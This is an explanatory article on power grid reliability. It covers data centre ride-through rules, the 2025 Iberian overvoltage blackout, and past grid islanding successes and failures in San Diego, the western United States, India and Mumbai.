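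That document, issued on 4 May 2026, is a higher-level alert. Its seven actions include collecting the protection settings of each data centre, testing new sites with voltage 10% above and below normal, and installing recorders to capture each site's behaviour during a fault. Another action is for utilities to work with data centre owners, where possible, to improve ride-through as far as the equipment allows. It also calls on utilities to prevent losses of computing load after faults that relays clear normally, but it excludes load that customers disconnect themselves, as the Virginia data centres did in 2024. NERC could require companies to reply, but it could not penalize them for ignoring the actions. Eleven weeks after the alert, data centres in Virginia moved another 3,800 MW of load to backup power.

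POWER Magazine cites NERC's 2026 reliability review, which counted two losses of more than 1,000 MW of data centre load during 2025 and found that such events had become more frequent in Texas since 2023. *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* describes a NERC study of 26 disturbances in Texas between January 2023 and September 2025, in which cryptocurrency mines lost between 17% and 95% of their load within milliseconds. These counts partly reflect growth in the number and size of sites, so they do not show that individual sites have become more sensitive, but the total loss matters more to the grid.

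Mandatory rules are coming, but the first ones will not require data centres to stay connected. On 16 July, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file standards by 31 December. *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* (Patel, 2026) reports that the drafts passed their final industry ballot in October. Wharton explains that this first phase covers connection requirements and data for computer models, including data on ride-through. NERC expects to set minimum ride-through limits in 2027.

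The standards apply to sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kV or more, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). In May, NERC was considering a lower threshold of 20 MW and 60 kV. The higher threshold spares owners of smaller sites the paperwork, but a cluster of 40 MW sites with identical settings could disconnect together, as one large site does.

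Texas has moved faster. Its utility regulator approved ride-through rules for data centres in July 2026 (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*). PJM proposed its own requirements in September. Its *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) would apply them to existing sites that expand to 50 MW or more, or make other major changes, from 1 November 2026. A separate category covers sites that had started a connection study or signed an agreement before then. In November, NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

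Rules that apply mainly to new or expanding sites will not quickly change the data centres that disconnected in 2024 and 2026. But where a site disconnected because a counter reached its limit on voltage dips, the owner may only need to raise that limit, as wind farm owners in South Australia did within weeks.

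## Why did load shedding fail to save Spain and Portugal in April 2025?

Load shedding failed on 28 April 2025 because high voltage was disconnecting power plants, and cutting off customers does not lower voltage. In July 2021, when Spain and Portugal lost their links to France, relays had cut off enough load to stop the fall in frequency. The same kind of relays operated in 2025, but both countries blacked out within seconds. More than 50 million people lost supply, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 hours in parts of Spain. These figures come from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the final report that a panel of 49 European experts published in March 2026.

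### How a lost generator raises voltage

Voltage rises when part of a grid produces more reactive power, measured in megavars (Mvar), than the equipment there absorbs. Power plants can absorb reactive power while supplying ordinary power. If a plant disconnects while absorbing reactive power, the absorption stops at once and the voltage around the plant rises. The grid also loses the plant's ordinary power, so the frequency tends to fall at the same time.

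Transmission lines add to the rise. A line's electric field produces reactive power, and its magnetic field consumes it:

net reactive power produced = B × V² − 3 × X × I²

where V is the voltage between conductors, I is the current, and B and X are fixed properties of the line. Production depends on voltage and hardly changes with load, but consumption grows with the square of the current. With round values for a 100 km line at 400 kV (B = 0.0004 siemens, X = 30 ohms), the formula gives:

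| Power carried | Current | Produces | Consumes | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 693 MW | 1,000 A | 64 Mvar | 90 Mvar | absorbs 26 Mvar |
| 346 MW | 500 A | 64 Mvar | 22.5 Mvar | supplies 41.5 Mvar |

Halving the flow therefore makes this line raise voltage instead of lowering it. When a distant power plant trips, flow drops in the same way on the lines that carried its output to customers. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* notes that high voltage is most common on lightly loaded networks, for example on sunny days when local solar panels supply much of the demand.

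Power plants have relays that disconnect them when the voltage is too high. Disconnecting one plant can raise the voltage enough to disconnect the next, which raises the voltage again. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calls this an overvoltage cascade.

### Two oscillations and their remedies

In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage in Iberia twice began to oscillate. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), a report by the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, traces the first oscillation, at 12:03, to a probable control fault in a solar plant in the province of Badajoz. The second, at 12:19, was slower and of a well-known kind, in which distant parts of the European grid swing against each other.

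Operators damped both oscillations by reducing exports to France, connecting more lines and fixing the flow on a direct-current link to France at 1,000 MW. But the extra lines produced reactive power, and lower exports reduced the load on existing lines, so the voltage rose. The oscillations had also pulled the average voltage down, and operators had disconnected shunt reactors, the coils that absorb reactive power, to support it. They began to reconnect reactors at 12:22. They also requested a gas plant in Andalusia to help control the voltage, but it needed an hour and a half to start.

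### The last 90 seconds

Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to keep a fixed ratio between reactive and active power. At the permitted limit, a plant absorbs about 0.2 Mvar for every megawatt it produces, whatever the voltage. From 12:32:00, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, partly to follow new schedules. Albustami and Taha calculate that this removed about 100 Mvar of absorption. Because of the fixed ratio, the cut in output made the already rising voltage rise faster.

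The three large trips in the table below are from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a slide summary of the panel's findings. Most of the later times are from a Spanish government committee's June 2025 report, published by La Moncloa, the prime minister's office.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz trip, 727 MW |
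| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip, 928 MW |
| 12:33:19.6 | Imports from France peak at 3,807 MW, and Iberia falls out of step with Europe |
| 12:33:20.2 | Frequency passes 49.5 Hz, and pumps start to disconnect |
| 12:33:20.6 | Frequency passes 49.0 Hz, the first step for customers |
| 12:33:21.5 | The last alternating-current line to France opens |
| 12:33:22.0 | Frequency passes 48.0 Hz, the sixth and last step |
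| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stops, and the grid collapses |

The Granada transformer had been drawing 165 Mvar of reactive power from the grid, so its trip removed more absorption than the entire 500 MW reduction had in the previous minute. According to Red Eléctrica, the voltage there rose from below 418 kV to 424 kV after the trip. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) reports that when the Badajoz plants tripped 19 seconds later, the last voltage reading at one of their substations was 434 kV.

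The exact order of events is uncertain. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that some recordings lacked accurate time stamps and that its list may omit some trips. Red Eléctrica could identify only 834 MW in the third group of trips, but the change in frequency implied a loss of about 1,150 MW.

### Why the relays acted so late

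Spain lost about 2,000 MW in the three groups of trips, but the frequency barely moved at first because the rest of Europe supplied the missing power. At 12:32 Spain was exporting 1,500 MW to France, and less than 80 seconds later it was importing 3,807 MW. As long as Iberia stayed synchronized with the rest of the continent, its load-shedding relays measured a nearly normal European frequency. The voltage in south-west Spain was already close to its limit.

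The frequency fell sharply only when imports had grown too large for the link to hold the two grids together, so the relays first acted after the system was lost. Klaus Kaschnitz, one of the panel's two leaders, put the point of no return at 12:33:18, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring, coordination*. ENTSO-E's summary dates the start of load shedding to 12:33:19, and the government committee's finer-grained log puts the first pump disconnection at 12:33:20.24.

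The panel's simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia would not have helped much. Iberia had slightly more than ENTSO-E recommends, and the peninsula would have lost synchronism in the simulations even with a higher value.

### What load shedding achieved

The pumps and customers that relays disconnected had some effect on frequency. The government committee's log shows when the frequency passed each step, which gives the average speed of the fall in between:

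| Step | Time | Average fall since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 49.0 Hz | 12:33:20.60 | |
| 48.8 Hz | 12:33:20.76 | 1.25 Hz per second |
| 48.6 Hz | 12:33:21.00 | 0.83 Hz per second |
| 48.4 Hz | 12:33:21.38 | 0.53 Hz per second |
| 48.2 Hz | 12:33:21.82 | 0.45 Hz per second |
| 48.0 Hz | 12:33:22.04 | 0.91 Hz per second |

By the fifth step, the frequency was falling almost two-thirds more slowly. Load shedding was only part of the reason, because the flow on the French lines was swinging wildly. At 12:33:20.5 Iberia was briefly sending 5,587 MW to France, and the fall would have slowed anyway as that flow shrank. Still, the steps were mostly far enough apart for relays and breakers to operate in time. The fall slowed again for about half a second after the last step, then sped up as more power plants disconnected, and the relays had no steps left to respond with.

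The amount of load cut is only partly known. The committee counts cuts of 2,037 MW from pumps and about 1,402 MW from large customers connected directly to the transmission network. Most of the load in the plan was on local networks, and Red Eléctrica reported in June 2025 that the companies running them had not supplied enough data to show how much they cut or when.

A rough calculation suggests that the load-shedding scheme was large enough to replace the lost imports. Iberia lost about 4,900 MW of imports when its lines to France and Morocco disconnected, counting the French flow at its peak. European rules require relays to be able to cut 45% of load, which would cover that loss on any grid with more than about 11,000 MW of load. Iberia's load in July 2021 was three times that. But the scheme could not also replace the power plants that kept disconnecting because of high voltage. Relays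 also disconnected some feeders with solar panels, which reduced the benefit of shedding load by an unknown amount.

### Did cutting load make the voltage worse?

Load shedding contributed to the overvoltage of July 2021 by unloading transmission lines. The Spanish government committee concluded that load shedding may also have added to the voltage surge in April 2025, because demand was low and the lines were already lightly loaded. In the committee's view, the automatic defences failed because they were unsuited to the event, not because they were too small.

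Red Eléctrica's position sounds more favourable to the relays. Its press release *The SO presents its report* (2025) says that the defence systems activated as planned but could not isolate an incident of this kind. However, the operator's full report is more definite than the committee about the side effect, saying that load shedding raised the voltage and extended the problem from the south into the northern half of Spain. This admission is more credible because Red Eléctrica has an interest in showing that its own equipment worked.

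The expert panel also found that the plans in both countries performed as the rules required. According to its report, as Albustami and Taha cite it, overvoltage was widespread both before and while the relays cut load.

The recorded times support the panel. One transformer tripped at 12:33:20.65, when the grid voltage was 456 kV. The frequency had fallen below 49.0 Hz only 0.05 seconds earlier, too recently for relays to have disconnected many customers, although the pumps had begun to trip. According to the panel's classification of the incident, reprinted by the blog gruizlegal (2026), Spanish voltage was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds. The 400 kV grid was dead about seven seconds after the first pump tripped, so at least nine of those 16 seconds came before any load shedding.

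Load shedding therefore probably raised the voltage somewhat, but it is very unlikely to have caused the blackout. Without load shedding, the frequency would have reached 47.5 Hz sooner, and power plants would then have disconnected because of the low frequency. Measured by how much load stayed connected, load shedding neither rescued the grid nor made the outcome worse, since everyone lost supply.

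### Where automatic control was missing

Several kinds of equipment could have lowered the voltage, but they were off, needed an operator to switch them, or were set not to respond to it. At 12:32 operators had connected about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity. They switched the reactors by hand and had no time to connect the rest. Albustami and Taha report that the panel concluded manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Only generators, converter stations and STATCOMs (electronic devices that supply or absorb reactive power within a fraction of a second) could have responded in time.

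Renewable plants could have helped too, since many have electronic converters that can adjust reactive power quickly. But Spanish rules had them set reactive power according to their own power output instead of the grid voltage.

Gas, coal and nuclear plants did have to control voltage, but their performance is disputed. Red Eléctrica says they failed to absorb the reactive power the rules required. The panel found that several large units met their target less than 75% of the time, but also that the rules didn't specify how quickly plants had to respond and set no financial penalty for missing the target. Both accounts could be true. If the plants broke clear rules, Spain needs better enforcement, but enforcing rules that never required a fast response would not have stopped a voltage rise that took seconds.

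The committee's evidence about one plant supports Red Eléctrica. A unit in southern Spain, where the surge was worst, absorbed reactive power in a pattern unrelated to the voltage. It had responded as expected during an earlier overvoltage, so it was technically able to do more. Spain also had only 11 such thermal units running, the fewest on any day that year. Another unit in the south had broken down the evening before, and Red Eléctrica had decided that it could operate the grid without that unit from 9:00.

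The direct-current link to France kept sending about 1,000 MW out of Spain while the Spanish frequency collapsed, because operators had fixed its flow to damp the oscillations. The committee estimated that the link's other operating mode might have provided up to 3,000 MW more, counting the exports it would have stopped. But it doubted that this would have prevented the blackout, because the high voltage would have kept tripping power plants.

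### Power plants that tripped too early

Some power plants disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated. Newer plants had to withstand 440 kV at their connection to the 400 kV grid for at least an hour, and higher voltages briefly. Older plants had to stay connected up to 435 kV. The Granada transformer tripped when the voltage on its grid side was 417.9 kV, and Red Eléctrica calls that trip incorrect.

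The relay at Granada may nevertheless have measured a real overvoltage, because it was on the 220 kV side of the transformer, facing the power plants. A transformer has adjustable contacts, called taps, that change the ratio between its two voltages. At the normal ratio, 418 kV on one side gives about 230 kV on the other. If the owner had set the taps 8% higher in response to an earlier low voltage, the same 418 kV would give 248 kV, above the 245 kV at which Spain operates that part of the grid. Red Eléctrica thinks something like this happened, because taps move too slowly to follow a rapid rise. The rules apply at the connection to the grid, so the owner would still be responsible, but changing only the relay's setting might expose the plant's equipment to excessive voltage.

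The evidence for the Badajoz trips is weaker. Red Eléctrica describes them as inappropriate too, but it had no high-speed recordings from the two substations. The last reading, 434 kV, was 1 kV below the limit for older plants, and the voltage may have risen afterward. For some other trips, the owners told the panel they had no fault recordings, so the panel could not find the cause.

Better relay settings would have helped, but Spain also let its grid run too close to the voltage at which plants could disconnect. The grid could operate at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal and most of Europe. An older plant could therefore follow the rules and still disconnect as soon as the voltage rose above 435 kV.

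A smaller overvoltage had shown the danger six days earlier, on the evening of 22 April, when it disconnected large industrial customers and some of the substations that connect power plants. The energy ministry asked Red Eléctrica to explain and received its answer shortly before 11:00 on 28 April, about an hour and a half before the blackout.

### Changing the defence plans

In its voluntary recommendations, the panel said Europe's defence plans should detect fast voltage changes and respond to them before the usual measures fail. It also said that load-shedding relays should avoid opening feeders that are exporting solar power, and that operators should be able to follow the flow on each feeder in real time. Its recommendations for preventing a voltage surge include automatic switching of shunt reactors, voltage control by renewable plants and a normal voltage limit of 420 kV in Spain.

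Connecting reactors automatically when the voltage is high is probably the simplest remedy, because the equipment already exists. The settings would need care, because the voltage was swinging by up to 30 kV half an hour before the blackout, and a scheme that reacted to each swing could have connected and disconnected reactors at the wrong moments. A fixed block of reactors can also pull the voltage too low, so STATCOMs and power plants would still have to make the fine adjustments.

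Albustami and Taha propose software that would warn operators earlier. For each possible event, such as a trip or a change in output, it calculates the voltage at every overvoltage relay and predicts which relays would operate next. It also looks for a fast change in reactive power that would prevent those trips. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, the method flagged every event that led to a second trip within the relays' operating time. Nobody yet knows how well it would work in a control room, where it would need accurate relay settings and measurements from inside power plants. Spain lacked much of that information in 2025. The software marks a plant as uncertain when the data are too poor to call it safe, but operators would have little guidance if many plants were marked this way.

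Spain acted on voltage control before the panel finished its work. In a statement published by Strategic Energy, industry associations said that Spain changed its rules on 12 June 2025 to let renewable plants take part in voltage control. Red Eléctrica also began to run more conventional plants and to slow down changes in solar output. In an analysis given to the government committee, one company found that voltages were steadier after 28 April, even with similar amounts of solar and conventional generation. This suggests that the slower changes helped, or that plants had begun to follow the rules more closely. These measures make a voltage surge less likely, but the load-shedding relays still can't stop one.

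Overvoltage also caused a blackout in North Macedonia in 2025, according to an 18-member panel whose findings Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026. ENTSO-E had earlier described the Iberian blackout as the first of its kind in Europe. Two such blackouts in one year, on grids of very different sizes, make it harder to blame the Iberian collapse on Spain's unusually high voltage limit alone.

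## When does splitting a grid into islands save part of it?

When Spain and Portugal blacked out in April 2025, the rest of continental Europe kept its power because relays had opened the lines across the French border. A split can save an area if its generators can supply the customers still connected, and if relays can balance supply and demand before the generators disconnect. Most of New England kept its power this way in 2003. San Diego in 2011 and most of Mumbai in 2020 lost power even though automatic schemes had separated them from the main grid.

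### Planned and unplanned splits

Controlled islanding means opening a chosen set of lines so that each part of the grid can run on its own. Utilities treat it as a last resort. *Improved Spectral Clustering for Multi-Objective Controlled Islanding of Power Grid* (2017) points out that islanding requires several accurate, coordinated actions and gives the grid a severe shock even when they all succeed. Reconnecting the islands is slow and complex.

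Out-of-step protection acts only after generators have lost step, and it opens the line where it is installed, regardless of the balance between generation and load on each side at that moment. Utilities can allow out-of-step relays to trip only on lines where a split would do the least harm.

In an accidental split, relays open lines one by one to protect equipment, and the boundary forms wherever the last line happens to trip. Most of the islands in the August 2003 blackout formed this way.

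### Where and when to cut

Planners try to keep generators that swing together in the same island, because an island whose own generators fall out of step will break up again. They also try to cut lines that carry little power. *Multi-Layer Spectral Clustering Approach to Intentional Islanding In Bulk Power Systems* (Znidi, Davarikia and colleagues, 2019) presents a two-stage algorithm for this. It first groups the points of the grid whose frequencies rise and fall together, then searches for the boundary that interrupts the least active and reactive power without dividing those groups. In simulations of a standard test grid with only 39 connection points, it found a workable split quickly enough for real-time use.

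The amount of power flow a split interrupts only roughly indicates whether an island will survive. For example, an area that imports 500 MW on one line and exports 500 MW on another is in balance, although separating it interrupts 1,000 MW of flow. *A Spectral Representation of Power Systems with Applications to Adaptive Grid Partitioning* (2021) gives more direct conditions. Supply within each island should nearly equal demand, and the island's lines must be able to carry the new flows. An island that meets both conditions may still fail to settle at a stable voltage and frequency. Most mathematical models of islanding leave out these voltage and frequency changes, because simulating them for every possible boundary would take too long.

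The timing of a split matters as much as its location. Splitting too early cuts customers off from a grid that might have recovered, but by the time of a late split, surges and low voltage may already have disconnected the generators the island needs. *A New Index based on Power Splitting Indices for Predicting Proper Time* (2023) describes an earlier scheme that analyses the swings between generators and signals a split when the whole grid is becoming unstable. Relays that track how fast the resistance measured on a line is changing then open the lines.

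### An island 8% short and an island 50% short

Suppose two islands on a 50 Hz grid each have 1,000 MW of load and an inertia constant of 4 seconds. One has 920 MW of generation and the other has 500 MW, with every generator at full output. Relays in both islands cut 5% of load at 49.0 Hz and another 8% at each of five steps down to 48.0 Hz, which just meets the European rules. Each cut takes effect 0.15 seconds after the frequency reaches its step.

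| | 8% short | 50% short |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 920 MW | 500 MW |
| Initial fall in frequency | 0.54 Hz per second | 6.25 Hz per second |
| Time to reach 49.0 Hz | 1.8 s | 0.16 s |
| Load cut | 130 MW in two steps | 450 MW in six steps |
| Balance after the last cut | 50 MW surplus | 50 MW short |
| Frequency at the last cut | 48.8 Hz | just under 47.5 Hz |

The first island survives. In the second, the frequency falls past five of the six load-shedding steps before the first cut takes effect. The relays finish cutting load in less than half a second, but by then the frequency is below 47.5 Hz, where large European power stations may disconnect. Losing even one of them would bring down the island.

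The second island's frequency falls so fast partly because it has fewer machines running for the same load, and so less inertia. With twice the inertia, its last cut would take effect at about 47.9 Hz. The island would still be 50 MW short, but load drops as frequency falls, and this might just close the gap.

### Areas that stayed supplied in 2003, 2021 and 2025

Two large areas inside the region of the August 2003 blackout kept most of their supply, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. One was an island made up of most of New England and Canada's Maritime provinces, which separated from New York together. New England had been sending New York almost 600 MW, so the island started with a modest surplus. A surplus is usually easier to correct than a shortage, because governors can reduce a generator's output even when it has no spare capacity. South-western Connecticut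 stayed attached to New York and blacked out.

The other area was an island with about 5,700 MW of load, mostly in western New York. The island included the large hydroelectric plants on the Niagara and St Lawrence rivers, and it later helped restore supply in the rest of New York and Ontario. Nobody had planned either area's boundary, so both areas were lucky in where the lines tripped.

The separations on the French-Spanish border depended less on luck, because the link is a natural weak point and has out-of-step relays. In July 2021 the larger side had been exporting power to Iberia, so losing the link barely disturbed it. In April 2025 the Iberian grid was already collapsing and drawing heavily on France when the relays acted. Keeping the lines closed could not have held the two grids in step, and the power surges would probably have disconnected more equipment in southern France. They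 would have been less likely to bring down the whole continent, which had far more generation than Iberia.

### San Diego, 8 September 2011

The San Diego blackout began when a 500 kV line from Arizona tripped. NYSRC's *San Diego Blackout Presentation* (2023) says the affected area was importing about a third of its 7,900 MW load. The power that the Arizona line had carried shifted to smaller lines and to five 230 kV lines running south from the San Onofre nuclear plant. Transformers and lines tripped over the next ten minutes, and the current on those five lines kept rising.

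An automatic scheme at San Onofre would open all five lines if their total current stayed above 8,000 A. FERC and NERC (2012) give this sequence for the last half-minute:

| Time | What happened | Current afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 15:37:55 | A line trips, and the neighbouring Imperial Valley draws its remaining imports through San Diego | 8,400 A |
| 15:37:58 | A remedial action scheme trips 432 MW of generation in Mexico | 9,500 A |
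| 15:38:02 | The same scheme opens the line to the Imperial Valley | 8,700 A |
| 15:38:21 | The San Onofre scheme opens the five lines | none |

The remedial action scheme was meant to protect a transformer in the Imperial Valley. That transformer was carrying only 38% of its normal rating and had its own overload relay, which would not trip below 178%. In simulations, opening the line without tripping the Mexican generators left the current at 7,730 A. The San Onofre scheme would then not have operated, and only the Imperial Valley would have lost power.

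The split created an island of San Diego, Yuma in Arizona and the Mexican state of Baja California. It cut off 3,400 MW that had been flowing in from the main grid, which was half of the island's load of about 6,800 MW.

The relays there came close to saving the island. They cut about 3,080 MW of load in San Diego, 512 MW in Baja California and 209 MW around Yuma, 400 MW more than the initial shortage. However, generators producing 590 MW in Baja California disconnected while the relays were still cutting load. This left the island roughly 190 MW short, and its frequency paused near 57.2 Hz.

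Three generating units in San Diego had relays set to trip them after 0.75 seconds at 57.3 Hz. These units and a smaller one tripped at about the same time, removing 570 MW. The frequency then fell below 57 Hz, and most of the other generators tripped. The whole island was dark 17 seconds after the split. Across the entire disturbance, about 2.7 million customers lost power.

FERC and NERC's simulations show that San Diego and Baja California would have kept power if the San Onofre scheme had not acted. The grid would have settled with minor overloads, although the report is inconsistent about whether Yuma would also have kept power. The evidence that the scheme worsened the disturbance is strong because the model closely reproduced the recorded flows.

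Southern California Edison, which owned the scheme, had classed it as a "safety net" and believed it did not have to study the scheme's effects. The scheme had never operated before. Nobody had coordinated it with the load-shedding relays or with the controls of San Onofre's two reactors, which tripped within ten seconds of the split. Their loss happened to help the rest of the western grid by removing 2,300 MW of its 3,400 MW surplus.

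Operators knew that the lines were above their 2,500 MW limit and believed they had 30 minutes to correct this, but they weren't monitoring the scheme's trigger, which was about 3,100 MW. The local utility estimated that it could have cut 240 MW of load in two to two and a half minutes. At the trigger's ratio of power to current, that is about 620 A, slightly less than the final excess of 700 A. Manual load shedding might therefore have narrowly failed unless operators also started more generation or kept the Mexican units running.

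The scheme was also a risk on ordinary days. FERC and NERC found that a false operation could black out San Diego whenever the city's load was above 3,500 MW, as it was for 851 hours in 2010. FERC (2015) announced a settlement in which the organization that had overseen the western grid agreed to pay $16 million. Investigators had concluded, among other things, that the organization did not know what either scheme could do to the grid.

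### The western United States, 10 August 1996

In 1996 the western grid's planned separation scheme was out of service. The official inquiry appears in the record of a congressional hearing, the House Committee on Resources' *Bonneville/Western U.S. Power Outage* (1997). After lines and generators failed in the Pacific Northwest, growing swings in power and voltage tripped the three main lines from Oregon to California. The power that had flowed down the coast surged through Idaho, Utah and Colorado towards Arizona, where the lines fell out of step.

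The scheme would have split the grid along that inland boundary. Utilities had stopped using it, except under certain conditions, after they completed another line between Oregon and California. Out-of-step relays and low voltage opened the boundary instead, one to two seconds later than the scheme would have. The grid broke into four islands:

| Island | Load lost | Generation lost | Extreme frequency | Back to normal after |
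|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern California | 11,602 MW | 7,937 MW | 58.3 Hz | 2.5 hours |
| Southern California to New Mexico | 15,820 MW | 13,497 MW | 61.3 Hz, then 58.5 Hz | 70 minutes |
| Pacific Northwest, British Columbia and northern Rockies | 2,099 MW | 5,689 MW | 60.9 Hz | 17 minutes |
| Alberta | 968 MW | 146 MW | 60.4 Hz, then 59.0 Hz | 6 minutes |

The inquiry thought a faster, better coordinated split might have reduced the damage in the southern island. This is plausible because nearly four-fifths of the load lost in the two islands that included California made up for local generators that had tripped. Those islands lost about 27,400 MW of load and 21,400 MW of their own generation, and the difference of 6,000 MW is close to what they had lost in imports.

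Some of those generators tripped because of low voltage, which a faster split might have prevented. Others tripped because of unstable boilers or low frequency, and splitting one or two seconds sooner may have made little difference to them. The inquiry did not estimate how much load the scheme would have saved. It asked for a study of that, the harm from a false operation, and the option of tripping load directly when the Oregon lines failed.

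The scheme went back into service at 1:01 the next morning. One utility did not receive proper notice of the change and enabled its part about three days later.

Alberta's separation was a side effect of governor action. The frequency in the north was too high, so governors reduced the output of Alberta's generators, and the province drew more power from British Columbia. Five minutes after the main split, the line between the two provinces overloaded and tripped while carrying 1,230 MW. Relays then cut 968 MW of load in Alberta. The generators had just reduced their output, so they probably had room to replace the rest of the lost imports.

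In the northern California island, automatic equipment reconnected customers too soon. This helped keep the frequency near 59.5 Hz for 75 minutes, which was too low for operators to reconnect the island to its neighbours.

### India, 30 and 31 July 2012

Parts of India's power grid collapsed on two successive days. At 2:33 a.m. on 30 July, the northern grid separated from the rest of the country and nearly all of it blacked out. The next day the northern, eastern and north-eastern grids collapsed together, cutting off power to more than 600 million people.

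CAG (2014), India's national auditor, notes that the grid had also come close to failing on 29 July. In its preliminary report, the grid operator blamed states that drew more than their share of power, a lack of spare line capacity and the failure of all the major protection mechanisms, according to *Grid indiscipline main cause of collapse* (Indian Express, 2012).

The northern grid should have had a good chance of surviving the first split. It was supplying about 38,000 MW and importing a little under 6,000 MW, so losing the imports left it about 15% short. Its load-shedding relays were supposed to be able to cut about 10,000 MW, some of it at set frequencies and the rest when the frequency fell too fast, but they cut much less. Power Line's *Grid Shock of 2012* (2012) reports that the electricity regulator ordered states to keep these relays in service after the collapse, which suggests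 that some had been switched off.

A few small islands survived. On 31 July they included part of Kolkata and a steelworks at Bokaro, both of which had their own power stations. These islands supplied only a small fraction of the load, but they show that matching generation to demand locally could save an area even when the regional defences had failed.

The official committee recommended more islanding schemes to protect essential services and speed up recovery, according to a government reply in the Parliament of India. An inquiry into a smaller failure in 2002 had already recommended reviewing Delhi's islanding scheme.

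### Mumbai, 12 October 2020

Mumbai has had an islanding scheme since 1981. On 12 October 2020, two of the four 400 kV circuits the city relied on were out of service. Tata Power, one of the city's suppliers, reports that the third tripped at 9:58 while carrying 644 MW. The fourth then overloaded and tripped at 10:05.

In Free Press Journal's *Power outage due to tripping of MahaTransco transmission lines*, the state's dispatch centre said that the scheme operated as planned, but that the networks of Adani and Tata Power also separated from each other. Adani's two 250 MW units kept supplying 385 MW of critical load. Tata Power's network had 1,033 MW of demand but only 864 MW of generation, so its frequency fell, two units at the Trombay plant tripped, and the network blacked out.

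Tata Power's network was 169 MW short, or 16% of its demand, so the scheme needed to cut a little more load. With an inertia constant of 4 seconds, the frequency would have taken about two seconds to fall from 50 to 47.5 Hz, which is long enough for relays to cut load. The scheme had probably cut a lot already. Mumbai lost 2,200 MW of load in total, according to Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra govt sets up six-member panel to probe power failure in MMR*, so more than 1,100 MW must have gone before the last 1,033 MW.

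The second separation may have done the harm. Adani's units had up to 115 MW to spare. If the two networks had stayed together and those units had reached full output in time, the combined shortage would have been only 54 MW, or 4% of demand. But steam plants raise their output slowly, so the larger island could still have collapsed, and Adani's customers would have lost power too.

Free Press Journal credits the islanding scheme with saving Mumbai 27 times before 2020, including in July 2012. The 2012 example is weak, because the western grid that supplies Mumbai did not collapse that month. The longer record is still some evidence for the scheme, but the city had changed since the scheme began. Free Press Journal also reports that a technical committee found local generation falling while demand rose, and that the state regulator called for a review of the balance between load and generation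 in the scheme.

According to a government reply in the Rajya Sabha (2021), India's upper house, trains had power again by 11:52 that morning, but full restoration took until 1:00 the next day. Only one power station in the area had kept running.

### What decided the outcomes

| Island | Shortage at the split | Load cut by relays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberta, 1996 | 1,230 MW | 968 MW | Survived |
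| San Diego, Yuma and Baja California, 2011 | 3,400 MW (50%) | about 3,800 MW | Collapsed |
| Northern India, 30 July 2012 | under 6,000 MW (15%) | well below the planned 10,000 MW | Nearly all collapsed |
| Adani network, Mumbai, 2020 | none | not reported | Survived |
| Tata Power network, Mumbai, 2020 | 169 MW (16%) after earlier cuts | not reported | Collapsed |

An island survives if the load actually shed covers both the lost imports and the generators that trip during the shedding. The size of the original shortage does not fully explain these results. Two of the islands that collapsed were only about 15% short, and North American planners must design load shedding for a shortage of 25%. In northern India, the relays cut less load than planned. In San Diego, they cut enough for the original shortage, but generators disconnected during the second or so that this took.

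The shortage still matters because it determines how much time the relays have to act. The basic weakness of the San Onofre scheme was that it acted only when the flow towards San Diego was very high, which was also when the area was least able to survive alone. Such a trigger makes sense if the larger grid is in danger and the smaller area is probably lost anyway, as on the French border in 2025. The California simulations found no such danger to the larger grid.

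## What separates the rescues from the failures?

Planners might be able to predict whether a scheme will work from five conditions: it measures the quantity that is failing, the disturbance is within its design range, generator settings are compatible with it, the load it is meant to shed is available, and it acts faster than the decline. Each condition explains several past outcomes, but in 2015 western Türkiye met the three that look strongest and still blacked out. The more general rule that an island must shed enough load to cover its losses is close to a statement of physics, so planners can't use it to predict which schemes will work.

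### Thirteen disturbances compared

The table gives the approximate share of load in the threatened area that stayed supplied just after the emergency actions. It omits the western North American break-up of August 1996 because its totals for lost load combine deliberate cuts with failures.

| Disturbance | What failed first | Automatic action that mattered | Load cut on purpose | Load kept | Verdict |
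|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North-eastern America, 1965 | A line relay with a low setting | Line relays | None by relays | Not known; over 20,000 MW lost | Worsened |
| Texas, May 2003 | Two nuclear units | Load shedding | 2,200 MW | 93% | Probable rescue |
| North America, August 2003 | Lines that touched trees | Zone 3 line relays | 25,600 MW | Not known; 61,800 MW affected | Worsened |
| Italy, 2003 | Lines from Switzerland | Load shedding, then generator trips | Not known | Almost none | Load shedding failed |
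| Western Europe, 2006 | An overloaded line | Load shedding | 18,300 MW with pumps | 91% | Rescue |
| San Diego area, 2011 | A line from Arizona | Separation scheme | 3,800 MW | None | Worsened |
| Northern India, 30 July 2012 | Links to other regions | Load shedding | Well below the planned 10,000 MW | Almost none | Load shedding failed |
| South Australia, 2016 | Three storm-damaged circuits | Wind farms' limits on voltage dips | Not known | None | Worsened |
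| Great Britain, 2019 | A line struck by lightning | Load shedding | 900 MW | 97% | Probable rescue |
| Mumbai, 2020 | The city's import lines | Islanding scheme | Probably over 1,100 MW | 15% | Partial rescue |
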